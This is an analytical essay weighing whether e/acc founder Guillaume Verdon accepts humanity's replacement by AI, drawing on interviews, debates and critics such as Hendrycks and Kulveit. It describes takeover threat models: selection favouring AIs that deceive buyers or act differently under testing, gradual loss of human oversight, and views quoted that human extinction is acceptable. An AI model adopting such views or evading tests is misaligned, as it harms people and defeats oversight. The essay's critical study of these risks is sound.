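Torres was much harsher in a 2024 Truthdig article, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, which placed e/acc on a spectrum of "pro-extinctionism." Torres summarized e/acc's attitude as "so be it" if humanity perishes, provided that the machines are conscious and colonize the universe. The summary is in Torres's own words, but the article also contains the best evidence any critic has produced for the charge.

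An e/acc manifesto said that humanity's overarching goal was to preserve the light of consciousness. In December 2022, a Twitter user asked Beff whether that consciousness had to be "human in essence". Beff agreed that it did not, replying, "Yes. Correct." He added that he was "personally working on transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter".

The exchange is short and serious, and Torres quotes both the question and the answer. The answer came from the founder himself, without a co-author, a year before Forbes named him. It is still limited evidence, because saying that the future does not need to include humans is different from saying that he wants them eliminated.

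In a 2023 podcast interview that Torres quotes, Verdon described a preference, built into our genes, for our family, our tribe, our nation and then "'team human' broadly". But he said that someone who cares only about their own team has no guarantee of always winning. He did not think that humans were "the final form of living beings", and he expected some other form of life to travel to the stars because humans adapt badly to other planets.

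Most of Verdon's passage is a reasonable forecast, since humans are badly suited to Mars. His description of loyalty to humans as a genetic bias is more revealing, because people often explain a preference this way when they are about to set it aside. But a biologist can explain parental love by natural selection and still love her children, and Verdon did not say in that passage that loyalty to humans was a mistake.

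Torres then argued that superintelligent machines would obviously take control, for the same reason that humans dominate chimpanzees, and that e/acc would not mind if our species disappeared as a result. Verdon rejected the forecast that machines would take control. Even if it is correct, his support for building them doesn't show that he accepts the result Torres expects. To find out, someone would have to ask him whether he would still build them if Torres were right.

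Torres applied the label "pro-extinctionist" so widely that it makes Verdon's position harder to see. Torres used it for Derek Shiller, a philosopher who argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Torres also used it for Elon Musk because his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to AI, though Musk says he is on humanity's side. Verdon is somewhere between Shiller's proposal to replace humans and Musk's wish to merge them with AI, but that range is too wide to tell us much about his views.

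In an essay quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres reserved "pro-extinctionism" for the claim that our species should be replaced, and used "extinction neutralism" for the claim that its survival does not much matter once posthumans arrive. Torres's list of Silicon Valley figures included Beff. Extinction neutralism fits the 2022 statements far better than pro-extinctionism does.

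Torres moved too quickly from biology to humanity. Writing about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Torres borrowed the e/acc founders' phrase and said that such people have no allegiance "to the biological substrate (to humanity)". Torres added the words in brackets, but people can stop caring whether humanity remains biological and still care about humanity.

Later versions of the charge cover more people but add little evidence about Verdon. In an introduction to an interview with Torres, Jacobin (2025) attributed to many technology leaders the view that it would be progress for digital posthumans to replace humans. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, described a belief system in which posthumans eventually succeed *Homo sapiens*, and called it "bonkers". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel wrote that Verdon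 wants AI developed as fast as possible, in her words "even at the expense of humanity". She supported this with the line about the biological substrate, which was then almost four years old.

Samuel also met people who explicitly accept replacement. At a September 2025 gathering in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity, a researcher from a major AI company told her that it was fine if humans did not survive at all. He reasoned that AI had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Beff had told Grimes something similar about language models, but he was arguing only that they were not monsters, not that human extinction was acceptable.

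### A world with less consciousness

The claim that Beff thinks a world with less consciousness would have lower value comes from a Discord message defending him. A commenter passed on the message, written by a friend, under Mowshowitz's article but did not share the friend's opinions. The friend gave no quotation or date, so this is a paraphrase of Beff's view.

Verdon and a co-author called the disappearance of consciousness from the universe "the absolute worst outcome", in a line that Torres quoted in the 2023 Truthdig article. Supporters of e/acc also acknowledged that better technology makes it easier to wipe out every conscious being in our part of the cosmos. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's view that Verdon would be happy with any future that produced enough entropy, and against the claim that he would be content with a dead universe or one run by machines that feel nothing.

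Valuing consciousness does not protect humans, though, even in a future that has room for them. Suppose one future contains ten billion humans and 990 billion machine minds, and another contains 1,001 billion machine minds and no humans. If each mind has the same amount of consciousness, the second future has more of it, so anyone who ranks futures only by their total consciousness must prefer the second.

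The principle does give Beff some reason to oppose a massacre, since killing eight billion people would destroy eight billion conscious minds. But by the same principle, the machines could make up for the loss by switching on eight billion more minds of their own, and most of us do not think that a murderer can make up for a killing by having a child.

The friend said openly that if people stopped having enough children, or an asteroid killed them all, it would be good from the e/acc perspective for AI to survive, because some highly conscious life is better than none. Many people who love humanity would agree. A couple with no living relatives might leave their house to a stranger rather than let it fall down, and nobody would think they had wanted their relatives dead. So preferring conscious machines to nothing doesn't show that someone would choose machines over people.

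The friend expected humans to survive on the grounds that markets tend to align AI with human interests by themselves. An AI that killed everyone would cause an enormous economic loss, so someone who believes in markets should not expect that to happen. This argument works as long as humans are the customers. A shoe company would be ruined if everyone died, but a company that sells electricity to data centres might lose little if its customers were already machines.

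### Supporters who like technology, and the denials

Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles have no view about the fate of consciousness. They like new technology, expect AI to bring better medicine and more wealth, and consider rogue AI so unlikely that they think slowing down would cause far more deaths than it prevented. Some are more afraid of governments or political opponents using AI to stay in power than of rogue AI. Someone who puts the chance of rogue AI at one in a thousand and the chance of permanent tyranny at one in five would gladly double the risk of rogue AI to halve the risk of tyranny. Someone who cares just as much about humanity but puts the chance of rogue AI at one in five would be horrified by that trade.

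This is a good answer to anyone who accuses the whole movement of wanting extinction, and Mowshowitz had largely conceded the point. But it does not help Verdon, because the dispute is about his more unusual statements.

The movement also denied the charge. Truthdig quotes Garry Tan, who wrote in the summer of 2023 that e/acc "is not 'replace humans with robots'" and that more technology means more humans as well as more AI. The e/acc newsletter posed the question "Do you want to get rid of humans?" and answered "No". It called human flourishing a core value and added, "We are humans, and we love humans." Another issue said that e/acc "isn't human-centric" and that consciousness is good as long as it is flourishing.

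Torres suggested that the denials might be marketing. That is possible, but a movement trying to hide its indifference to humans would not have announced in its own newsletter that it wasn't human-centric. The two issues are also consistent, since people can care about humans without thinking that humans matter most. The newsletter's "No" answers the accusation that the movement wants to get rid of humans, but leaves open whether the writers would put up with losing them.

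### Which accusation the quotations support

No dated quotation shows Verdon or Bayeslord wanting humans to disappear. Verdon's wish to move consciousness into inorganic matter comes closest, but that could happen without humans dying out. People who say he wants extinction have to rely on tweets that Mowshowitz paraphrased and readers disputed, or on sentences that Yudkowsky, Torres and Samuel wrote themselves.

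The accusation that Verdon would accept replacement is stronger. By December 2022 he had agreed that the goal he set for humanity could be met without human consciousness. In March 2023 one of the founders told Grimes that paths for spreading consciousness should get less investment if they proved less useful, and made no exception for the human path. A person with those priorities would probably accept a future in which machines flourished without people, even if he would prefer to have people in it too. This isn't certain, because Verdon had said what his goal required, and most people have more than one goal.

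The founders' principles support the mildest accusation best. If what matters is consciousness or intelligence in any form, the absence of humans is not in itself a loss. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes equivalence views from further-loss views. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance because people die in pain. On further-loss views, something more is lost because humanity no longer exists. The founders saw a further loss if consciousness ended everywhere, but if conscious machines survived, the founders could object only to how humans died out.

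One reader of *Unpicking Extinction* did not mind if humanity gradually changed into something else, but had "a hard time thinking of anyone who would murder me as a worthy successor". *Unpicking Extinction* also argues that because extinction is irreversible, even people who are unsure whether humans matter more than machines have a reason to put it off until they know more. The founders could accept that argument and keep their beliefs about machines, but they would find it harder to keep calling for acceleration.

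## Verdon's first interviews under his own name

Verdon's critics had mostly been guessing what he would say about a future without humans. In December 2023, podcast host Lex Fridman asked him whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon forecast that people would augment themselves and live alongside independent machines, and argued that markets would keep those machines friendly. He did not say what he would want if his forecast proved wrong.

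### The first video appearance

A few days after the Forbes article, Prisco linked to what he called the first video of Beff with Verdon's face. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he praised two of Verdon's remarks that don't bear on human survival, a call for "fuck you optimism" and a description of e/acc as a framework that others could adapt.

The video was probably Moment of Zen's *Who Is Beff Jezos?*, in which Verdon described his unmasking to a panel that included Bayeslord and Nathan Labenz. Upstream released a shorter cut on 8 December as *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). Most of the chapters cover journalism, central control and hardware, but the last is about the near future of AI.

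Nouns News' *Who Is Beff Jezos?*, a machine-generated summary, reports that Verdon predicted augmented humans would control fleets of AI, much like executives of companies whose workers are mostly AI. The software turned e/acc into "eak" and Beff into "Beth", so these may not be his words. If he did say something like this, it was friendlier to humans than anything in the Notes, because people would give the orders. But the forecast was about the next few years, and it left open what would happen once AI could do the executives' job better than people.

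### Whether AI will replace humans

Fridman released his interview, which lasts almost three hours, on 29 December. In it, Verdon says he announced Extropic's funding "last week", so they probably recorded it within two weeks of the Forbes article.

Verdon repeated the comparison of human-centred thinking to geocentrism and added that giving up human-centred thinking would benefit "our wellbeing". He also said that e/acc appreciates the process that created us "in a way that's not just centered on humanity". Fridman then asked whether it scared Verdon that AI might carry the flame of consciousness forward and replace humans.

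On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon didn't answer yes or no. He first recalled learning as a physicist that quantum computers could understand matter at tiny scales better than people could, and that "letting go of a bit of agency" gave scientists more power over the world. He thought humanity could make the same trade with AI. "We may dilute ourselves, right?" he said, explaining that many workers might be AI but that people would gain growth and prosperity.

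In a start-up, to "dilute" a founder's stake is to issue new shares to investors, which leaves the founder with a smaller fraction of a more valuable company. A founder whose stake falls from 60 per cent to 20 may be much richer, but the other shareholders can now fire him. Verdon described the gain in wealth but said little about the loss of control.

He then said that "the most likely future is one where humans augment themselves with AI". His examples were phones, a wearable AI pin and Tesla cars, which share some of their owner's experience and so become "an extension of yourself". This is a mild kind of merger, and he didn't mention uploading, though a year earlier he had told a Twitter user that he was working on moving consciousness into inorganic matter.

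He also expected AI "not anchored to anything biological", and said that this AI and augmented humanity "will coexist". This is his clearest statement that humans will still be around. He thought trade would keep the two on good terms, because it already does so for companies, which he regards as superintelligences made of people and technology. But companies have human owners, staff and customers, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how AI would treat people it did not need.

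Almost at once, he also predicted that, for physical reasons, we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth." That would mean humans will coexist with AI only if a world with humans in it grows fastest. Verdon said people could either join the acceleration or go "back in the forest" without technology. He left out a world that uses AI heavily but reserves some decisions and resources for people even when this slows growth.

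Up to this point, everything he had said about the human future was a forecast rather than a commitment.

### Duties to humans

He came closer to a commitment when Fridman worried about the damage AI might do by accident. Verdon answered that the possible benefits were just as large, and that we must bring about a grander future "out of responsibility to the future humans we could carry", meaning the additional people a bigger civilization could support.

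This is the most human-centred reason for acceleration that he had given. It resembles his opponents' longtermism and, like longtermism, makes avoiding extinction far more important than speed. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) accepted the goal of settling the universe for the sake of argument, and estimated that slowing AI down would mean losing a few galaxies a year at worst. That loss is negligible compared with even a small chance of destroying the whole future. Verdon would therefore have to show that going faster makes extinction less likely, or at least no more likely.

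Verdon made similar remarks elsewhere in the interview. He said that e/acc and EA both want to "ensure humanity flourishes" but differ over how to measure it. When he talked about aliens, he also treated AI as a possible threat, saying he wanted us to become "formidable as humans" so that neither a visiting civilization nor "a form of AI that disrupts us" could overwhelm us.

However, Verdon tended to move from humans to something larger when he stated his goals. Fridman read out four aims from an e/acc essay, including more human flourishing, population growth and spreading humanity beyond the Earth, and asked him to expand on them. Verdon replied that the goal was for "the human techno-capital memetic machine" to become self-aware and engineer its own growth. He said the machine consists of humans, technology, capital and memes. Humans are only one of these four parts, so the machine might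 be able to grow by replacing them.

Verdon was least protective of people now alive, including himself. Asked whether he would like to be immortal, he said, "I am for death." He wanted longer lives and bigger brains, because the world takes longer to learn than it used to, but he thought that companies, empires and people must eventually die to make room for something new. He didn't consider himself "an optimum that needs to stick around forever" and expected better versions to follow, "genetic forks, or other". This doesn't show that he would accept the death of the species, since many people accept their own deaths and still care a great deal about their grandchildren. But his reason, that a system must shed old parts to keep adapting, doesn't obviously apply only to individuals.

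### The probability of doom

Fridman asked Verdon for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill all or most humans, and Verdon refused to give one. He said that a proper calculation would have to cover every possible future, but people evolved to dwell on the frightening ones. He also said that civilization is chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million becomes about as large as the quantity being forecast in 20 days.

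Chaos rules out detailed predictions, but not all useful ones. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day next year, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Verdon relied on this distinction himself. He had just called one future the most likely, and he went on to say that physics makes growth more likely. If civilization is too chaotic for doomers to estimate the risk of extinction, it is also too chaotic for him to be confident of coexistence. Earlier that year, he had also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe himself, at "zero or near zero".

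His point about fear is also weaker than he made it sound, because he conceded that treating the unknown as dangerous is "a good heuristic for survival".

He said that he asks doomers to describe the chain of events leading to our doom and give a probability for each step, and that one step is often physically impossible or very unlikely. This is a reasonable way to test one story, but it can make the total risk look too small. A chain of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening in full. If there were ten independent chains like that, the chance of at least one happening in full would be about two-thirds.

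Verdon then said that one of the biggest existential risks was that a few companies and a government might end up with all the powerful AI. He called this "the darkest timeline" and thought it much more likely than the scenarios people had learned to fear from the *Terminator* films. He plainly cared how people would live. But most people survive under a tyranny, so we can't infer from his fear of tyranny how he ranks human survival against the growth of intelligence.

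Fridman tried to connect the two dangers by asking whether an AI might itself become the dictator and decide that "humans are dispensable". He recalled Jonathan Swift's satirical proposal that the rich should eat the children of the poor, and said such calculations leave out the basic value of human life.

Verdon had a good opportunity here to say that humans matter whether or not they are useful, but he talked about management instead. He said that even an AI chief executive would struggle to take in the information if 10,000 employees all reported to it, so control works best in layers and AI will probably break up into many smaller systems. He may be right that no single machine could run the world, but people could be as dispensable to many machines as to one.

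### How buyers would tame AI

When Fridman brought up Hendrycks's argument that evolution will favour AI over humans, Verdon agreed that AI was evolving. He thought this was good news, because people are doing the selecting. His reasoning, put together from several of his answers, runs as follows:

1. Whoever puts an AI to use is liable for the harm it does, or should be.
2. Buyers look after their own interests, so they pay for AIs that reliably do what they want.
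3. AIs that people pay for keep running, while the others fall out of use.
4. Developers copy and improve the ones that sell.
5. Over many generations, AI therefore becomes better at serving people.

Verdon compared this to the way "we domesticated wolves and turned them into dogs". He did not state the fourth step, but without it there would be selection among existing AIs and no evolution. The defender of Beff whose message appears under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* had the same idea in mind when calling e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy.

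Much of this is true. Hendrycks also put usefulness first in his list of traits that help an AI spread, and he described how people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer once it became slow and insecure. Fear of lawsuits also makes companies careful.

Liability is least effective against the largest harms, though, and could not be enforced at all after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can release an AI that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Releasing the AI for a profit of $50 million would make sense for its shareholders.

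The second premise also concerns buyers rather than humanity, and an AI that serves its buyer loyally can still harm other people. Hendrycks imagined companies telling their AI agents "don't break the law", and less scrupulous rivals telling theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will usually earn more, so more companies will want one.

### What else selection rewards

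Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. It operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Selection then favours behaviour that Hendrycks calls selfish, meaning that it helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends anything.

Several selfish traits would help an AI even in a market where every customer chose freely. An AI that only seems useful can sell as well as one that is useful. Companies will hesitate to switch off an AI that has worked its way into their daily operations. An AI that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who will then want to keep it. In each case customers keep the AIs they prefer, as Verdon said, but their choices favor AIs that are good at getting people to keep them.

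On the problem of deceptive products, Verdon replied that customers would want proof, so independent auditing firms would appear, and that free speech would let the truth get out. Hendrycks's example of Volkswagen is quite a good test of this argument. The company fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. Independent researchers noticed the difference, which supports Verdon's argument, but by then the cars had been on sale for years. A clever AI might also be harder to catch, because unlike the cars, it could change its behaviour when researchers changed the test.

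Hendrycks also denied that the market had so far selected for safety. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Modern AI learns for itself and is far more capable, but even its makers don't fully understand it. He wrote that there were commercial reasons to prefer safer systems, but that the demand for performance outweighed them.

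The wolf analogy is also misleading about speed and ability. People had thousands of years to breed dogs and could inspect every litter, whereas Hendrycks expects that millions of generations of AI could pass in a human lifetime, with AIs designing their own successors. Dog breeding also involved a more intelligent species taming a less intelligent one, so if AI becomes much more intelligent than we are, the analogy suggests that AI will tame us.

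Verdon's best answer, which he gave to Fridman, was that "humans plus AI is a very powerful combination", and it wasn't clear to him that "pure AI would select out that combination". Hendrycks accepts that varied groups often make better decisions than uniform ones, and that AIs might want humans on their teams at first. But he wrote that adding toddlers to a jury does not make it more accurate. For some years after Deep Blue, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today the person contributes almost nothing.

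Augmentation may only postpone the difficulty. Computer chips switch about a million times faster than neurons fire, so Hendrycks estimates that a machine could do 11 days' worth of human thinking in one second. The best possible AI assistant would make a person far more capable, but a rival who lets the AI act without waiting for a human will be faster still. The person might keep up by replacing more and more of their brain with hardware. Whether humans would then have survived depends on which kind of survival one cares about.

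### When humans are no longer the main buyers

Verdon said that "right now" we run the AIs that are useful to humans. His argument for a lasting peace depends on this remaining true, but he gave no reason why it would. People lost similar control over the dogs they brought to Australia thousands of years ago. Once those dogs no longer depended on people for food, nothing kept them obedient, and their descendants, the dingoes, now hunt for themselves.

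Humans could lose their influence over AI without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose people do 99 per cent of the spending that determines which AIs survive, and AI-run businesses, buying whatever helps them grow, do the other 1 per cent. If human spending rises by 2 per cent a year and machine spending by 20 per cent, machine spending catches up after 28 years. After 50 years, people are spending 2.7 times as much as they did at the start, but this is less than 3 per cent of the total, so an AI that pleased people and neglected the machines would be serving only a small part of the market.

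An economist might object that businesses have always bought from one another. Steel mills buy iron ore, but only because somebody eventually wants a car. As long as people own the businesses and take out the profits, machine spending is indirectly human spending. This is a good objection, and it shows that ownership matters more than who places the orders. But a business that reinvests all its profits can grow faster than one that pays some to its owners, and owners who don't understand what their AI managers are doing may find it hard to insist on being paid.

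In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this sort of erosion could end in an existential catastrophe. They expect ordinary incentives to gradually reduce human influence over society's main systems, without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. This scenario is a better test of Verdon's position than a sudden robot uprising, because he also expects gradual change. He told Fridman he did not believe in a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control.

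*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to catastrophe. AI becomes capable, so businesses adopt it widely, and it displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. No single AI or company causes the disaster, and nobody intends it. This also defeats the first premise of the market argument, because a court cannot hold anyone liable for a harm that millions of reasonable purchases produced together.

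These forecasts may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. But Verdon can't easily raise this objection against Kulveit and colleagues, since he makes the same assumption and is trying to make it come true.

Pensioners are a more hopeful example, because younger workers support them even though they produce little. If societies will do that for the old, they might do it for everyone once machines do the work. But pensioners can vote, they have working children, and the people who pay for them expect to grow old. Governments also have reasons to keep the public content, because they depend on workers for taxes and on soldiers for defence. A government that got its revenue and its army from machines would have fewer such reasons.

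Verdon said he wanted everybody to "own a piece of the future" while defending open-source AI, and he was thinking of programmers who want to contribute to it rather than people without jobs. But widely shared ownership would keep people important as customers after they stopped being useful as workers, as long as their property rights held.

Verdon was less careful about political influence. He told Fridman that AIs would eventually "make good points about how to steer systems in our civilization", and that we should hear them out. It would be foolish to ignore good advice just because a machine gave it, but Hendrycks describes how people stop checking an AI after months without needing to correct it, and each decision to stop is sensible on its own.

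Very unequal partners can still stay together. Hendrycks mentioned reef corals, which give algae shelter and receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae make. But corals and algae each supply something the other needs, and humans may have little to offer an advanced AI. He concluded that people could sustain such a partnership only by imposing it artificially, and that competition would put constant pressure on the rules. Verdon told Fridman that heavy-handed regulation was the wrong way to make AI safe. When Fridman asked whether there was any argument for caution, Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution".

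## The 2024 debates with Connor Leahy and the Bankless hosts

Fridman had let Verdon answer questions about human survival with forecasts, but Connor Leahy was less patient. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), a podcast released on 3 February, Leahy spent much of three hours trying to find out what Verdon valued apart from what physics favours. Verdon admitted that growth was not the only thing he valued for its own sake, but the exchanges viewers quoted don't show whether he also valued human survival in that way.

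Most of those quotations come from viewers' notes, and some are paraphrases. One viewer called the conversation chaotic and hoped they hadn't misunderstood it.

### What Verdon would ban

Leahy began by asking whether there was any technology that society should ban, a question that takes up fifteen minutes in the show's chapter list. Verdon eventually conceded that society might have to ban some technologies. One viewer felt closer to e/acc in practice, because they thought AI safety research was valuable but not urgent, but complained that Verdon "bounces around" fairly direct questions.

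Leahy explained on Twitter afterwards that he asks questions like this because, before arguing about whether advanced AI is dangerous, he wants to know whether the answer would matter to his opponent. It would not matter to someone who would publish an AI's code for anyone to use even if the AI were dangerous, a position Leahy said more than one of his opponents had taken. In the debate he asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter should be open to everyone, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be.

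Verdon's concession brought him a little closer to passing Yudkowsky's test from two months earlier, which was to name something that would make him back off. But his reason for banning a technology need not involve humans. One of Leahy's examples was a device that collapses the false vacuum. Some physicists suspect that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. If it dropped to a lower one anywhere, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Such a device would destroy machines as well as people, so anyone who wants a flourishing civilization of any kind would ban it.

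The two men also discussed leaded petrol, which damaged children's brains. Someone who cared only about the amount of intelligence in the world would want it gone too. To distinguish concern for humans from concern for intelligence, Leahy needed an example of an invention that would kill people but leave conscious machines thriving. The chapter list includes no such example.

As his own counterexample, Verdon asked what would happen if there were dangerous aliens, presumably to show that a civilization can also die because it grew too slowly to defend itself. That is true, so Leahy could not treat caution as free of risk. But nobody has found aliens, while several companies are trying to build the machines Leahy fears.

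### "Why do you like friendship?"

The debate then turned to whether growth is the same as value. As the viewer reconstructed it, Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. Leahy answered that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, and suggested that evolution had hard-coded it in humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was confusing what is with what ought to be.

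The viewer thought this unfair to Verdon, who had only offered a cause for Leahy's feelings. It is reasonable to ask where a value comes from, but Verdon would be mistaken if he meant that friendship is valuable only because it helped our ancestors to multiply, and that Leahy therefore favoured growth without knowing it. People like sweet things because sugar kept their ancestors alive, yet millions of them drink diet cola, which has almost no energy in it, because they want the sweetness itself.

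This bears on human survival because, if friendship matters only for helping groups grow, machines that cooperate better without it would be an improvement, and there would be no reason to keep friendship or the creatures who feel it. But if friendship matters in itself, a civilization that grew faster without it would have lost something. Machines might also have friends, in which case Leahy's list doesn't guarantee humans a place either.

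Leahy apparently compared Verdon to a Fisher-Price toy version of Nick Land. One of Leahy's supporters took this to mean that Land had followed his ideas to the conclusion that human extinction would be good, whereas Verdon "wouldn't even look". If the supporter's account is right, Verdon neither accepted human extinction in the debate nor ruled it out.

### Free energy and the false vacuum

About an hour and a half into the debate, Leahy got Verdon to agree that e/acc is not about maximizing entropy. Verdon said it was about maximizing free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc's supporters should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum, since that would release an enormous amount of energy.

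The viewer wrote, "Holy mother of bad faith." Another reader defended the question. We normally assume that a person who says he values something also values other things and would make exceptions. But Verdon had presented his values as a consequence of physics, and the exponent in the theorem he relied on contains the entropy produced and no term for exceptions. The reader therefore thought it fair to take Verdon literally.

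Verdon could have given a good answer. Free energy is energy that can do work, and after the vacuum collapsed nobody would be left to use it. A third reader hinted at this by asking how anyone would harness the energy of a collapsing vacuum. The Notes described turning free energy into "utility", which also requires a user. This answer makes e/acc much less absurd, but it doesn't protect humans, because the user could be a machine.

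Leahy's supporters thought he was applying Goodhart's law, which says that when people push hard on a measure of what they want, they tend to improve the measure but lose what they wanted. A school that pays teachers for exam results may produce pupils who do very well in exams but can't do anything else. Growth has been a fairly good measure of human welfare for two centuries, since richer countries have mostly had healthier people. Leahy worried that a civilization that pursued growth for its own sake would keep doing so after growth no longer reflected human welfare.

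The most favourable account of Verdon's performance came from the same viewer, who said that Leahy's method could refute anybody. By that method, someone who likes puppies would let the crops fail because everyone was busy cuddling, and someone who wants to stop AI should welcome human extinction, since that would stop it. The viewer thought that both men plainly wanted "humanity/life/something" to spread, and that they should have started from there. The suggestion is sensible, but that phrase glosses over their whole disagreement. Leahy needed to find out whether the thing that spreads has to include humanity.

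A supporter of Leahy's answered that nobody wants to stop AI for its own sake. Stopping it is a means of staying alive, so it gives no one a reason to welcome extinction, whereas Verdon had presented growth as good in itself. The defence of Verdon therefore succeeds only if he also valued other things for their own sake.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who took extensive notes with timestamps, recorded that at least once Verdon "briefly" but clearly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only terminal values, meaning things he valued for themselves. Mowshowitz had accused Verdon two months earlier of being fine with everyone's death, so he had no motive to invent a point in Verdon's favour. The admission is further evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of Verdon as caring only about entropy.

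But the admission does not make clear what the other values were. Consciousness is the most likely one, given what he had already written about its disappearance. Leahy's question about the vacuum could not show whether conscious machines without humans would satisfy him.

### Mowshowitz's three Beffs

Mowshowitz thought Beff Jezos seemed like several different people in one debate. He described the first, whom he called "Actually Based Beff Jezos", as a reasonable man who argued about how much risk was worth taking and asked excellent questions, many of which had no good answers. Mowshowitz disagreed with him on central points but would have been happy to work with him.

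The second Beff was bolder but still civil. He made much stronger claims, then treated them as the same as the reasonable ones. Mowshowitz wished that he would "fully own or disown each of his positions". The third Beff, the caustic one from Twitter, did not appear, though he was posting there again soon afterwards.

During the debate, each man accused the other of "bait and switch". Philosophers call a similar habit motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle whose owner farmed the bailey in peacetime and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. For example, a speaker might claim that growth is the good, say when challenged that he only meant growth has usually helped people, and return to the first claim once the challenger has gone.

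This is a fair complaint about what Verdon said about humans in these months. He had told Fridman that e/acc wants humanity to flourish, and then described its goal as the growth of a machine in which humans were one part of four. With Leahy he seems to have shifted similarly between treating growth as the only good and treating it as one good among several. Listeners worried about extinction will remember the milder statement, but anyone who tries to hold Verdon to it will find that he also made the stronger one.

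A kinder explanation is that Verdon had not settled the question. People who haven't often give different answers in the same afternoon, particularly when someone is shouting. The Beff persona doesn't explain the switching well, because a three-hour debate has no algorithm that rewards extreme statements, and Mowshowitz said we cannot know which Beff is the real one. Mowshowitz also thought that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar pictures of how things work, with a few differences that change what each of them would do.

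### Rolling the dice

Leahy saved his main argument for the last half-hour, or perhaps had been trying to reach it all along. He said that advanced AI was only the most pressing example of a broader problem, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. What he cared about was "the stewardship of technology". His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Some possible technologies are so powerful that a single serious mistake with them would destroy civilization.
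2. A civilization that invents as fast as it can, without preparing, takes some risk of such a mistake with every invention.
3. It cannot learn from the mistake, because nobody is left.
4. If it never stops taking these risks or reduces them, it will eventually be destroyed.

He said that "eventually you roll death" and that the world is not ergodic. In an ergodic process, what happens to one player over a long time resembles the average over many players at once. This is roughly true of a casino's earnings but not of Russian roulette, where five in six players survive one round and anyone who keeps playing eventually dies.

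A constant risk of 1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. If the risk instead halves every decade, the chance of surviving forever is about 82 per cent. So the fourth step is right as Leahy stated it, for a civilization that "doesn't even try", but it is not an argument against technology as such, because long-term survival is likely if people reduce the risk quickly enough.

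When Leahy said that humanity would be in trouble without policy and better institutions, Verdon replied, according to the viewer's notes, that we should do all that but that it was "far too early". This is a bigger concession than the one about bans, because it commits him to restraint at some point. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon said only that he didn't think it was now, and Leahy shouted that Verdon had no plan.

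The viewer took Verdon's side again and compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars, a problem that people will understand better when they have it. A critic answered that if astronomers found a comet with a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, no one would wait until it was overhead. The examples differ in how long preparation takes compared with how much warning people get. A Martian colony would fill up visibly over decades. But if making AI safe takes twenty years of research, and the first unmistakable sign of danger comes two years before a disaster, research that starts at that sign will finish eighteen years after the disaster.

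Another reader thought Verdon's view was simpler than his physics made it look. Philosophers in this debate often use Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing marbles from an urn, where a black marble destroys whoever draws it. As the reader summarized Verdon's view, humanity has drawn marbles quickly since the Industrial Revolution, and most have been good and none black, so it should carry on. The reader called this a good argument because it rests on experience, but added that technology had often been good only because governments stopped mine owners from keeping the gains while miners lost their limbs.

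Our survival so far is less reassuring than past experience usually is, because only a species that has avoided extinction can look back on its record. Our record is also short. If the risk of extinction were one in a thousand each year, we would have had a 78 per cent chance of surviving the past 250 years, but would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand.

Near the end, the conversation turned to Neanderthals, as it had on Moment of Zen a year earlier. The viewer listed this under "platitudes" and wrote nothing else about it.

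### Whose happiness?

Six days after the Leahy debate appeared, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released a friendlier interview, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024), in which the hosts still asked good questions. They had already talked to several of Verdon's opponents, including Yudkowsky and Leahy, and listed those episodes under the heading "The Decels". Their outline gives the topics and the time spent on each, but not Verdon's answers, so we can say only what each question tests and which answers his other statements support.

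They spent ten minutes on "Maximizing Human Happiness?", a natural question for someone who values growth, because an economy can grow without making anyone happier. They then discussed the bottom half of society. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in 24 years even if the poorer half of the population gets none of the increase, and anyone who measures success by growth alone has no reason to object to that.

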